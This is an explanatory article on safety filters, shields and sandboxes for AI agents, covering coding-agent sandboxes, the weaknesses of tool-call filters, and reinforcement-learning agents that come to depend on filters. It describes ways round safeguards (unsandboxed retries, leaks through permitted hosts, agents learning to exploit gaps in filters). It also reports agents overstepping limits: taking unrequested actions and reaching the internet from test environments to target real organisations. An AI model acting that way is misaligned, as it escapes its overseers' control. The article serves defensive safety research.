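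The trade-off between safety and completion remained when the predictor changed. With Qwen as the agent, enforcing Gemini's predictions raised safety by 2.7 points and lowered completion by 1.1, while enforcing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions raised safety by 3.7 points and lowered completion by 2.5. Enforcement also used more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). On HarnessAudit, it used 6.31 times as many per task as running without prediction, averaged over the agents, and on IS-Bench it used 3.15 times as many.

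### Predictions several steps ahead

Because these filters are meant to look ahead, Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions on recorded runs. Each model was given the history and a proposed action, and had to predict whether a particular action, from the current one up to the sixth, would break a rule. On IS-Bench, they tested only up to the third action.

Overall accuracy often stayed high at longer distances, but several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions and named the right rule less often. Accuracy can stay high despite these failures because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, found a fairly steady share of the risks when it judged a later step directly.

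This test is harder than predicting the effects of an action. To judge the sixth action, the model must also predict what the agent will do before it, and the recorded run contains only one of many possible continuations. So some of the errors are about the agent's choices rather than its environment. A shield avoids this difficulty because it only checks whether a safe continuation exists.

### Why an enforced predictor helps

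Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions by deleting the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text, damaging its key words, or filling it with empty phrases. With unrelated text, the Qwen agent scored 88.6 for safety, higher than the 85.1 it scored with intact predictions. They conclude that safety gains can persist without valid predictive content.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because all four versions kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky. Even without the predictor's reasons, the filter could still block actions the predictor considered dangerous. The result shows that Qwen didn't need the reasons to stay safe, but they helped it finish its work. With unrelated text, its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9, probably because an agent that doesn't know why an action failed the check has trouble finding a better one. GLM showed a similar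 pattern, while Gemini became less safe and less successful when the explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged.

In the fifth version, the filter allowed actions that the predictor classified as risky and blocked those it classified as safe. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the prediction with the observed result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

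| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.8, 83.6 | 64.4, 85.7 | 69.5, 88.1 |
| Intact prediction | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |
| Observed result | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |

A filter with reversed judgement gets the best safety scores because the agents do almost nothing. Most proposed actions are presumably harmless, so this filter blocks most of them, and the safety score only subtracts points for violations. A high safety score is therefore evidence of good predictions only if the agent also gets its work done.

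Inactivity doesn't explain every gain, however. With intact predictions, Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points while its completion score fell by only 1.2. The predictor may have correctly identified the dangerous actions. But the filter also makes the agent reconsider, and a second attempt might be safer even if the block was arbitrary. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a filter that blocks equally many actions at random or one that asks the agent to think again without any prediction. It also doesn't compare the predictor with a judge that rates only the current action, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from looking ahead.

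Lin and colleagues provide some evidence on this last point. They removed next-state prediction from DreamGuard and had it score the current state instead. On a benchmark of security risks, it still flagged about as many unsafe runs (76.1%, down from 77.2%), but the share of safe runs it wrongly flagged rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. In this filter, prediction mainly reduced unnecessary blocks.

Many violations remained with the observed results too, and for Qwen and GLM these results were no better than the predictions. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that agents don't use reliable information faithfully. The check may also be too narrow, since it covers one action and only the rules available to it. Running an action in a copy shows its immediate effect, but not how the agent will later use the result. For Gemini, observed results raised safety by 10 points over predictions, so better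 information helped at least one agent.

A filter can allow an unsafe action even when the agent tries to follow its advice. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The filter blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent then proposed pouring again, with the strip still live. The predictor's output described the danger as manageable with careful pouring and gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The filter allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

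## Sandboxes and the assumptions in their boundaries

A tool-call filter has to predict, at least roughly, what an action will do, which is hard for shell commands, as LEANGUARD's many blocks showed. A sandbox doesn't need this prediction, and its limits on files, network addresses, processes and credentials are the same whether the agent is careful, confused or following an attacker's instructions.

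### One command, two checks

Suppose a coding agent is working on a web shop and proposes the command "npm test", which runs the project's automated tests. Claude Code first checks the text of the command against the user's rules, one of which allows "npm test", so the command may run. But the text contains very little information about what the command will do. The instructions it runs are in the project's files and in packages that other people wrote, and the agent may have edited some of them a minute earlier.

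Lists of forbidden commands are similarly weak because there are usually many ways to write a command with the same effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround.

If the sandbox is on, the operating system restricts where the running program can write. On Linux, Anthropic explains, it also gives the program no network connection of its own. The program can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against a list of allowed ones. The same limits apply to any other program that the tests start.

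The table shows some things the tests might do. It assumes that Claude Code's sandbox has its default settings, and that the user answers the prompts and has already approved one host, the web interface of the shop's database.

| What the tests do | Text rule for "npm test" | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report to the project folder | Allows | Allows |
| Delete source code in the project folder | Allows | Allows |
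| Overwrite a file in the user's photo folder | Allows | Blocks |
| Start another program that overwrites it | Allows | Blocks |
| Send data to an unfamiliar host | Allows | Asks the user |
| Read a password file in the home folder | Allows | Allows |
| Delete customer records through the approved host | Allows | Allows |

The sandbox protects the photos even though nobody predicted the danger. Anthropic writes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". A wrong prediction about what a command does to local files (a dynamics error) therefore matters much less with a sandbox than with a tool-call filter. Specification errors still matter, because somebody has to decide which folders and hosts to allow.

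The sandbox also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes inside the project folder, where the agent needs to work. The *Balkanization* survey describes a test of how often coding agents take actions that nobody requested. When the prompt no longer stated what the user had authorised, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. A sandbox doesn't stop such actions if they stay within its limits. Some experimental sandboxes save snapshots, so the user can at least restore the earlier files.

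### Default limits in coding agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's computer start with no network access and can write only to the current workspace, which includes temporary folders. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access.

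Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files with passwords and keys, unless the user restricts this. The list of allowed hosts starts empty.

Both products also write-protect certain files inside the working folder, such as the agent's own settings, because a command that changed those settings might gain more access the next time the agent starts.

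Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore calls this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole agent inside a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it runs its own operating system kernel.

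Both companies present sandboxes partly as a remedy for approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop reading requests they see all the time. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that routine commands can run within limits the user has already accepted, so the agent has to ask only when it needs to go beyond them. This should help, since testers of Claude Code refused a dangerous command less often after seeing many requests. But the remaining requests matter most, and a tired user can still approve them without reading.

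### When a task needs more access

When a command in Claude Code's sandbox needs a new host, the user can allow that host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts along with the command, and the permission classifier reviews both. Its approval covers only that command. Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network, and the user can let a second agent review these requests. The second agent doesn't see actions that stay inside the sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest.

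Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Most database software, for example, can't connect through Claude Code's proxy, even to an approved host. After a failure like this, the agent may propose rerunning the command without the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed". If the user approves, the command runs with the user's full access to files and the network, although it may have needed only one connection.

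A rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A user who allowed "npm test" may have expected the tests to run inside the sandbox, but if they fail there, the same rule lets them run outside it without another prompt. Users can switch off these retries or require a prompt for each one.

Tools outside the shell need other checks. Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected app if the tool's description marks the call as destructive. This check works only if the developer labelled the tool correctly.

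### What the boundary takes for granted

A sandbox protects only what its designer thought to put out of reach. Suppose the web shop's customer records are in a remote database, and the agent has a valid key for it. The user asks the agent to clear out the old test orders, but the key also works on the live database. The agent confuses the live database with the test one and deletes real orders. The sandbox allows this because the connection is to an approved host. The files on the local disk are unharmed, but restoring a snapshot of that disk doesn't bring back the orders, which were stored remotely.

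The proxy couldn't have recognised the mistake, since by default it doesn't read the contents of encrypted connections. Hiding the key wouldn't have helped either. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, and the proxy then inserts the credential into requests to chosen hosts. This makes the key harder for a command to steal, but the proxy would still have added a valid key to the deletion request. A key that works only on the test database would have prevented the mistake, because the database would have refused the request. But somebody has to know about the key to limit it this way, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect.

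The sandbox must also enforce the boundary its designer intended. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if software the sandbox needs is missing, though administrators can make it exit instead. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that can confine the whole agent, makes its list of protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover code repositories that the agent creates later. The list can become outdated while the agent runs, just like a reading that a tool-call filter relies on.

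In 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and an account by OpenAI disclosed that agents had reached the public internet from misconfigured test environments that testers had believed were offline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a wrong assumption about a channel it had permitted. According to its *Incident Report*, it had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, but some used it to target real people and organisations.

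A permitted channel can also leak information. The agent can send anything it can read to any permitted host that accepts uploads, so file limits and network limits depend on each other. With Claude Code's default read access, a single approved host may be enough for a leak, even if the user approved it only to download a package.

Finally, the software that enforces the boundary may have flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cites an OpenAI incident as a reason to harden the sandbox itself, in addition to verifying that it is sealed where intended. Anthropic also added an action filter behind the sandbox, a classifier that blocks a tool call when an agent in a test unexpectedly gains internet access.

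### Deriving a tool's effects from its code

A fixed boundary treats every call alike, but the same action can be fine for one task and harmful for another. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the boundary to each call. The first problem it addresses is that an agent usually knows a tool only from its description. In the paper's example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but its code also sends the length of the text to an outside server, and even the length may be too much to disclose for a confidential project.

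The method first analyses the tool's code without running it and lists every effect that some input could cause. Here those effects are writing files and sending data over the network. If the user's policy forbids network use for confidential projects, the filter can block the tool regardless of its description. But the analysis can't determine where the tool will write, because each call specifies the file's location. Under a policy that permits writing only to the project folder, the filter would therefore have to block every call.

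To avoid this, the tool's developer wraps the instruction that writes the file in a small sandbox of its own. With each call, the user's software sends a list of the folders that the policy allows for that call, and the write fails if the location is outside them. Because a developer might forget a wrapper or ignore the settings, a second analysis of the code verifies that every effect goes through a wrapper and that nothing in the tool can alter the settings. The user also needs evidence that the tool server is running the analysed code, which some hardware security features can provide.

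Adam and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions for three situations, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one situation, the agent copies a configuration file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key only in the harmful version.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
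| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the GitHub example, the full method can hide the file with the key and still publish the rest of the project. The fixed sandbox allowed network access, and blocking it would have prevented both the leak and the harmless publication.

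Six hand-picked cases show that the design can work, but not how often it would. The test also assumed a correct policy for every request, including the knowledge that a particular file was sensitive. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and similar analysis is much harder for Python and JavaScript, which developers use for many of these tools.

The analysis also stops where the tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. The prototype limits web access by domain, so it can't permit an agent to read social media posts while forbidding it to publish one. The shop's live database would still be at risk for the same reason. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that the *Balkanization* survey covers, comes closer to solving this. It checks the web requests themselves, because any change to a website must reach the site's server as a request, but somebody still has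 to specify which requests are harmful.

There is little evidence on whether isolation or finer access rules work better. The survey covers 39 papers, including five on isolation and six on access control, but none of these eleven compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Adam and colleagues' table is a small comparison of this kind. The survey found that all the enforcement mechanisms it reviewed assume a correctly written policy. It describes policy mistakes as plausibly at least as large a source of risk as enforcement failures, but none of the papers measured how often such mistakes occur.

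## Agents trained behind a filter and their dependence on it

An agent trained with an active filter may learn to avoid the actions the filter blocks, or it may keep proposing them because nothing bad ever happens when it does. Both kinds of agent can look equally safe until the filter misses an unsafe action or someone switches it off. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks and games, with a few tests on real robots.

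### Which action gets the credit

A learning algorithm must determine which actions led to a reward, a problem known as credit assignment. A filter complicates this because the action the agent proposed may differ from the one that took effect.

Suppose the robot that drives towards a wall earns 10 points for stopping close to it without touching it. At 0.55 metres from the wall, its policy proposes to drive on, the filter brakes instead, and the robot earns its 10 points. The training software has to store an action and a reward for this step, and designers use three main methods to choose them.

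| Training choice | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Drive on | 10 |
| Penalty of 1 point per intervention | Drive on | 9 |
| Corrected action | Brake | 10 |

If the robot itself proposes braking, the software stores "brake" and 10 points in all three cases. Without a penalty, driving on and braking therefore look equally good, so training does not discourage the agent from proposing the unsafe action. It will probably keep proposing it, because neural networks tend to treat similar situations alike, and driving on was correct at 0.65 metres. Without the filter, the same policy would drive the robot into the wall at full speed.

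A penalty for triggering the filter makes the agent favour braking for itself only if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by leaving the braking to the filter. The filter brakes at the last safe moment, while an agent that is still learning to brake will often stop too early and earn less.

An agent penalised for blocked actions also learns some of the filter's errors. With the coarse water-tank shield, which uses ten-litre bands, the agent learns not to open the valve when the tank is above 70 litres, even where this would be safe, and it may continue to avoid this after engineers install a finer shield. When the filter fails to block a dangerous action, the agent receives no penalty for a block, so it learns about that danger only if the training environment itself punishes the result.

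Storing the corrected action gives the agent a good example of braking at 0.55 metres. But the data then contain no example of driving on at that distance, so the agent has to estimate the value of driving on from other situations. A preemptive shield leaves the same gap, because the agent chooses only from a list of safe actions.

### The 2022 comparison

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents in simulation, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, learning algorithm and training choice. They then tested each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

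In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit during the approach falls as the distance shrinks. The table shows how often agents docked in a two-dimensional version and a three-dimensional one. All the agents learned with PPO, an algorithm that updates a policy using data the policy has just produced. The filter handed control to a backup controller whenever it predicted that the backup could not keep the craft safe after the proposed action.

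| Training | 2D, filter on | 2D, filter off | 3D, filter on | 3D, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 81% | 79% |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 50% | 44% |
| Filter, penalty per intervention | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Filter, corrected action | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In 2D, agents trained behind the filter without a penalty for its interventions depended on it, and their success rate fell from 92% to 34% when it was off. The rate for agents penalised for each intervention fell less, from 73% to 46%. In 3D, the penalised agents did about equally well with or without the filter.

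Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in agents that train with a filter, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with that. Agents that had never trained with the 2D filter, and were not penalised for speeding, also did much better with it (73%) than without it (27%). Rewards gave both these agents and the unpenalised ones trained with the filter little reason to keep to the speed limit. The missing penalty therefore probably explains more of the dependence than training with the filter does. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalised for speeding were among the best in both tasks and did not need a filter afterwards. Such agents have to break the rule to learn it, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real spacecraft.

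The agents' total scores suggest why the penalty for interventions worked in 3D and not in 2D. Agents earned 1 point for docking, lost 0.001 for each intervention and lost at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In 2D, the filter kept the craft below the limit, so the agents behind it could incur only the intervention penalty. Those penalised for interventions triggered the filter 108 times per episode and lost only 0.11 points for it. In 3D, the agents not penalised for interventions scored −33 on average with the filter on. Only speeding penalties can explain such a low score, so this filter must have let some speeding through. The agents penalised for interventions in 3D probably learned mainly from the speeding penalty. If so, agents learned less about safety behind the filter that worked better. Hamilton and colleagues did not test penalties of different sizes.

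Agents can also depend on a filter for safety even when their success rate barely changes without it. In the 2D task with another filter, which used a precomputed safe set, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps, while agents trained with the penalty broke it about once per run.

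In the third task, agents had to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. Except for those that learned from corrected actions, PPO agents trained behind the filter, with or without a penalty, never triggered it in the final tests and did just as well without it. This task rewards agents for keeping the pendulum near the vertical, far from the unsafe angles, so good performance and safety require the same behaviour. The agents that learned from corrected actions triggered the filter 28 times per episode, and without it the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average. In the docking tasks, learning from corrected actions mostly produced agents that couldn't dock. One likely reason is that PPO is designed to learn from its own policy's choices, and the filter's corrections may be actions the policy would rarely choose.

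Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, an algorithm that also learns from older stored experience. The docking tasks are weak evidence for this difference because SAC agents succeeded in at most 11% of runs in any setting, with or without a filter.

The ten agents in each group differed only in their random seed, the number that determines an agent's initial network and its random choices during training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance. This is plausible, since seeds often have large effects in reinforcement learning, but the large standard deviations they cite aren't evidence for it in the case of success rates. A success rate of 34% always has a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points, whether each of the ten agents docks a third of the time or three almost always dock and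 the rest almost never do. Because the seed may matter, an engineer can't assume that if one agent is independent of the filter, the next one trained the same way will be too, and has to test each agent with the filter off.

They also describe a training choice that they had not yet tested. When the filter intervenes, the software stores both the corrected action with its real result and the blocked action with its predicted result. The wall robot would then learn, without crashing, that driving on at 0.55 metres ends in a crash. But the prediction comes from the filter's world model. If this model overestimates how strong the brakes are, the agent learns the same mistake, so it and the filter can no longer correct each other's errors.

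### Removing a shield at once or gradually

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent can learn a safe policy while a shield protects it. They tested their shield, which assesses risks while the agent runs, in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the agent must avoid collisions.

An ordinary shield gives the agent no negative reward for blocked actions, so an unsafe action may look like a good alternative. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also tested "informed" shields, which give a negative reward for every action they block. Shielded agents performed better during training in all cases. In most experiments, however, their final policies were less safe without the shield than those of agents trained without one. This happened with informed shields too, and the researchers conclude that an agent trained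 with a shield still needs it after training.

The informed shields' failure shows that penalties don't always prevent dependence. A likely reason is that a shielded agent rarely gets into dangerous positions. It may learn that certain actions are bad in the positions it visits, but it gets no practice at escaping the positions the shield keeps it out of. Once the shield is gone, a single mistake can put the agent in one of those positions.

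*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proposes phasing the shield out slowly, instead of removing it all at once, to reduce the agent's dependence on it. The agent can then learn to imitate the shield while it still has some protection. Carr and colleagues report that these agents stay safe after the shield is gone. They also found that agents that had never had a shield still acted unsafely at times, even after training.

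Part of the benefit comes from what the agent explores early on. In an environment described by Carr and colleagues, one region is a dead end, one always leads to the goal, and one leads to the goal but carries a small risk of disaster. An untrained agent that chooses at random enters the good region in only a third of its attempts. If the risky region has the shorter path to the goal, the agent may come to prefer it before the first disaster happens. A shield closes off the other two regions, so the agent gathers all its early experience in the good one.

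During the fade-out, the agent can make real mistakes. Carr and colleagues recommend fading out shields that are stricter than necessary, for example where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical to safety. Removing the shield can also make the finished agent easier to verify, since the analysis no longer has to include it. The results are consistent with those from Snake, because an agent that gradually loses its shield can learn from the consequences of its own choices before it has to act without one.

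### A proof that a permanent filter costs nothing

Many engineers never intend to remove the filter, so the important question for them is whether training behind it makes the agent worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under certain conditions, it doesn't.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that takes effect when the agent proposes action a in state s. A perfect filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to leave the system in a state from which the system can avoid failure forever.

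The value V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. Behind the filter, it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. For an agent that has no filter but may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }.

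Both equations take the maximum over the same set of actions, because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged and lets no unsafe action take effect. The equations therefore have the same solution. If an agent behind the filter comes within a small amount ε of the best possible value, the agent and filter together come within ε of the value of the best safe policy. As training brings ε closer to zero, the filter causes no loss of value relative to that policy in the limit.

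This is compatible with the docking results, because the proof covers only agents that keep the same filter after training. It doesn't rule out agents that go on proposing unsafe actions forever. For the wall robot at 0.55 metres, "drive on" and "brake" are equally good proposals behind the filter, so a policy that always proposes driving on can be optimal in the theorem's sense and still depend completely on the filter to avoid crashing.

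The conditions are strict. The system must start in a state from which it can stay safe, and neither its dynamics nor the filter may change over time. The learning algorithm must converge, however much training that takes. Above all, the filter must be perfect for the real system. A shield can meet the usual definition of minimal interference and still fail this condition, as the water tank's shield does when the real pump is weaker than the shield's model allows.

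If the filter blocks safe actions as well as unsafe ones, the agent stays safe but may earn less reward because it has fewer actions to choose from. If the filter misses some unsafe actions, the agent can still choose them, and training will lead it towards any that earn more than the safe actions do.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop, and agents using it committed no violations during training. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether a proposed action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

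The first filter made its predictions in the same simulator that ran the task, so its world model was correct, which makes the zero less surprising. The zero also doesn't include the filter's own training. The filters used a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the driving tasks. That policy presumably crashed many times as it learned what to avoid. Training a filter this way works in a simulator, but a real car would need a filter from another source or one that transfers well from simulation.

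### Learned filters on robots

Two studies from autumn 2026 trained robots behind learned filters, which don't meet the theorem's conditions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter and an agent together. The filter is a neural network that changes each proposed action as little as possible while avoiding predicted harm. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints walked near areas reserved for people. It stayed out of them in about 80% of 4,096 runs without a filter and in 99.95% with the filter (about two failures). With the filter, it kept 97% of the unfiltered reward.

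In two simpler tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that had not learned from the filtered results of their proposals. In a driving task, the share of safe runs behind the filter fell from 100% to 98.4%, and the reward fell by more than half. In a second task, where an object had to stay within a certain distance of the centre, safety fell from 100% to 97.5%. An agent that hasn't learned from filtered results can therefore be less safe behind the filter than one that has. They suggest that such agents propose more unsafe actions, and that having so many of these in the filter's training data makes a good filter harder to train. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the agent and how much from a worse filter.

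In the second task, the object earned the most reward outside the safe area, so the agent had a reason to leave that area. Zhang and colleagues varied how much weight the filter's training gave to predicted harm. At half the usual maximum weight, 99.99% of runs stayed safe. At a quarter, almost none stayed safe, and the agents earned more reward. This fits the prediction that training leads agents towards gaps in a filter when there is something to gain. But a filter this weak might also have let through unsafe proposals from any other agent, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

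Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players behind this filter and kept it on during games. They also added the filter to players trained without it. The table shows simulated results for this game, averaged over all opponents.

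| How the players trained | Safe games, without and with the filter | Games won, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Game ends after a violation | 70%, 69% | 68%, 46% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 69%, 77% | 51%, 42% |
| Limit on expected violations | 47%, 71% | 22%, 31% |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 68%, 76% | 63%, 50% |
| Behind the filter | not tested, 88% | not tested, 78% |

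Adding the filter after training made three of the four groups safer, but three of the four won fewer games. The group that had done best without the filter lost a third of its wins and became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that players trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter keeps interrupting them. An engineer who adds a filter to a trained agent therefore can't assume that the agent will still perform as well.

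In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots attack, the filter raised the share of safe games in all four groups. One group reached 91.5%, slightly more than the 90.0% for players trained behind the filter, but it won far fewer games. In this version, training behind the filter mattered more for winning than for safety.

Even the players that trained behind the filter committed violations in 10% to 12% of simulated games, so the filter doesn't prevent all of them. On a real robot playing against a person, 8 of 10 games were safe when the robot attacked and 9 of 10 when it defended. Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues reports what the trained agents do with the filter off, so neither shows whether the agents depend on it.

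The same gap limits *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026). The team trained agents to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. Each agent chose both a motor command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits earned more reward. The team also trained new agents with neither the filter nor its penalty. At the best point in training, their average wait was between about half and four-fifths as long as the original agents'. This shows that the filter and the penalty together helped the agents to learn, but not which of them mattered or how the original agents would have managed without the filter.

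The penalty was far larger than in the docking study. Each override subtracted 100 points, at least five times what these agents could earn in a single step. When the agents were performing best during training, the filter overrode less than 2% of their decisions in all three tasks. By the end of training, however, it overrode about 12% on average in two of the tasks, with large differences between seeds. A large penalty makes reliance on the filter less common but doesn't reliably prevent it.

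### How dependence adds to model error

A dependent agent can be harmless as long as its filter catches every unsafe proposal. If the filter is imperfect, each unsafe proposal gives it another chance to miss. Suppose it misses 1% of unsafe proposals, the misses are independent, and every miss causes harm. An agent that makes n unsafe proposals in an episode then causes harm with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1% for one proposal and about 18% for 20.

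A wrong world model can increase the number of unsafe proposals and the filter's miss rate at the same time. In one test, Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass of the cart and pole by 30% without giving the agent or the filter the new values. The share of decisions that the filter overrode rose from almost zero to 13.9%, so the agent relied on the filter most when the filter's model was wrong. All runs still stayed stable, and training agents with varying masses removed the problem.

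The next table continues the illustration with a higher miss rate and more proposals. None of its figures are measurements.

| Unsafe proposals per episode | Risk at a 1% miss rate | Risk at a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% |

Doubling either number raises the risk from 18% to 33%, and doubling both raises it to 55%. An engineer who tests the filter with a well-behaved agent would measure only the risk in the first row.

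Real misses are rarely independent, so the illustration can overstate or understate the risk. If a filter fails only on wet floors, and 1% of episodes take place on wet floors, harm still occurs in only 1% of episodes even if the agent makes 20 unsafe proposals in each. But if the agent is still learning and the missed actions earn more reward, it may learn to favour them, which would raise the miss rate. A language-model agent that tries again after a denial also makes more proposals.

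The number of interventions can differ between agents by far more than a factor of 20. In the 2D docking task, agents trained behind the filter without a penalty triggered it 137 times per episode, while agents trained without the filter but penalized for speeding triggered it 0.6 times. These counts can't be used in the formula, because many successive interventions may correct the same approach, and missing one may not cause a crash.

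None of these studies measures how an agent's unsafe proposals and a filter's misses combine to cause accidents. Zhang and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but the filter in it may have changed along with the agent. A direct test would take agents that have finished training and differ in how often they propose unsafe actions, let a known share of those actions through, and count the accidents. Without such a test, engineers can at least record how often the filter intervenes. A rising count suggests that the agent, the environment or the filter has changed. A low count is weak evidence of safety, because the filter doesn't record the unsafe actions that it mistakes for safe ones.

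## What language-model agents do after a block

When a filter blocks a language-model agent's action, the agent usually gets a message in place of the tool's output, whereas a robot's policy gets its next sensor reading as usual. The model reads this message before proposing its next action. It may then ask the user for permission, correct the call, repeat it, try another approach or give up. Runs without a filter contain no such messages, so they can't show how the agent will respond to one.

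### Two agents that differ only after a block

Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems, A and B, that each take two steps. The judge gives every action the same score, so it is equally uninformative in both. The first action is a violation with probability q. If the filter allows it, the second action is harmless in both systems. If the filter blocks it, system A's second action is harmless, while system B proposes a new violation with probability p.

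A filter that must stop every violation has to block the first action in both systems. It can then allow the second action in system A, but has to block it in system B. If q and p are both one half, the filter blocks an average of half a harmless action per run in system A and one in system B. The judge's accuracy and the unfiltered behaviour are the same in both systems, so no calculation based only on them can predict this difference.

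A second model of Ray's shows how retries can add to the risk. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of these are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scored ones. After a block, the agent makes one more proposal, which always gets a low score. But this second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high, and 2% of the time if it scored low.

Suppose the filter blocks only high-scored proposals. It misses the violations among low-scored first proposals, which occur in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs. An estimate from unfiltered runs would include only these violations, but retries after a block add another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the true risk is 36%.

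A filter that remembers what it blocked can block fewer harmless proposals under the same risk limit. In an example with invented numbers, a filter with this memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run while keeping the risk at or below 5%. Under the same limit, a filter that considers only the current score and step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. The example shows why a low-scored proposal is more suspect when it follows a high-scored one.

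### Running the agent again with a filter

Ray also ran a real agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on AgentDojo's tasks with no filter, a strict filter and a lighter filter. The agent faced the same attacks each time. The strict filter used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a low threshold, and the lighter one used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold.

| Result | No filter | Lighter filter | Strict filter |
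|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

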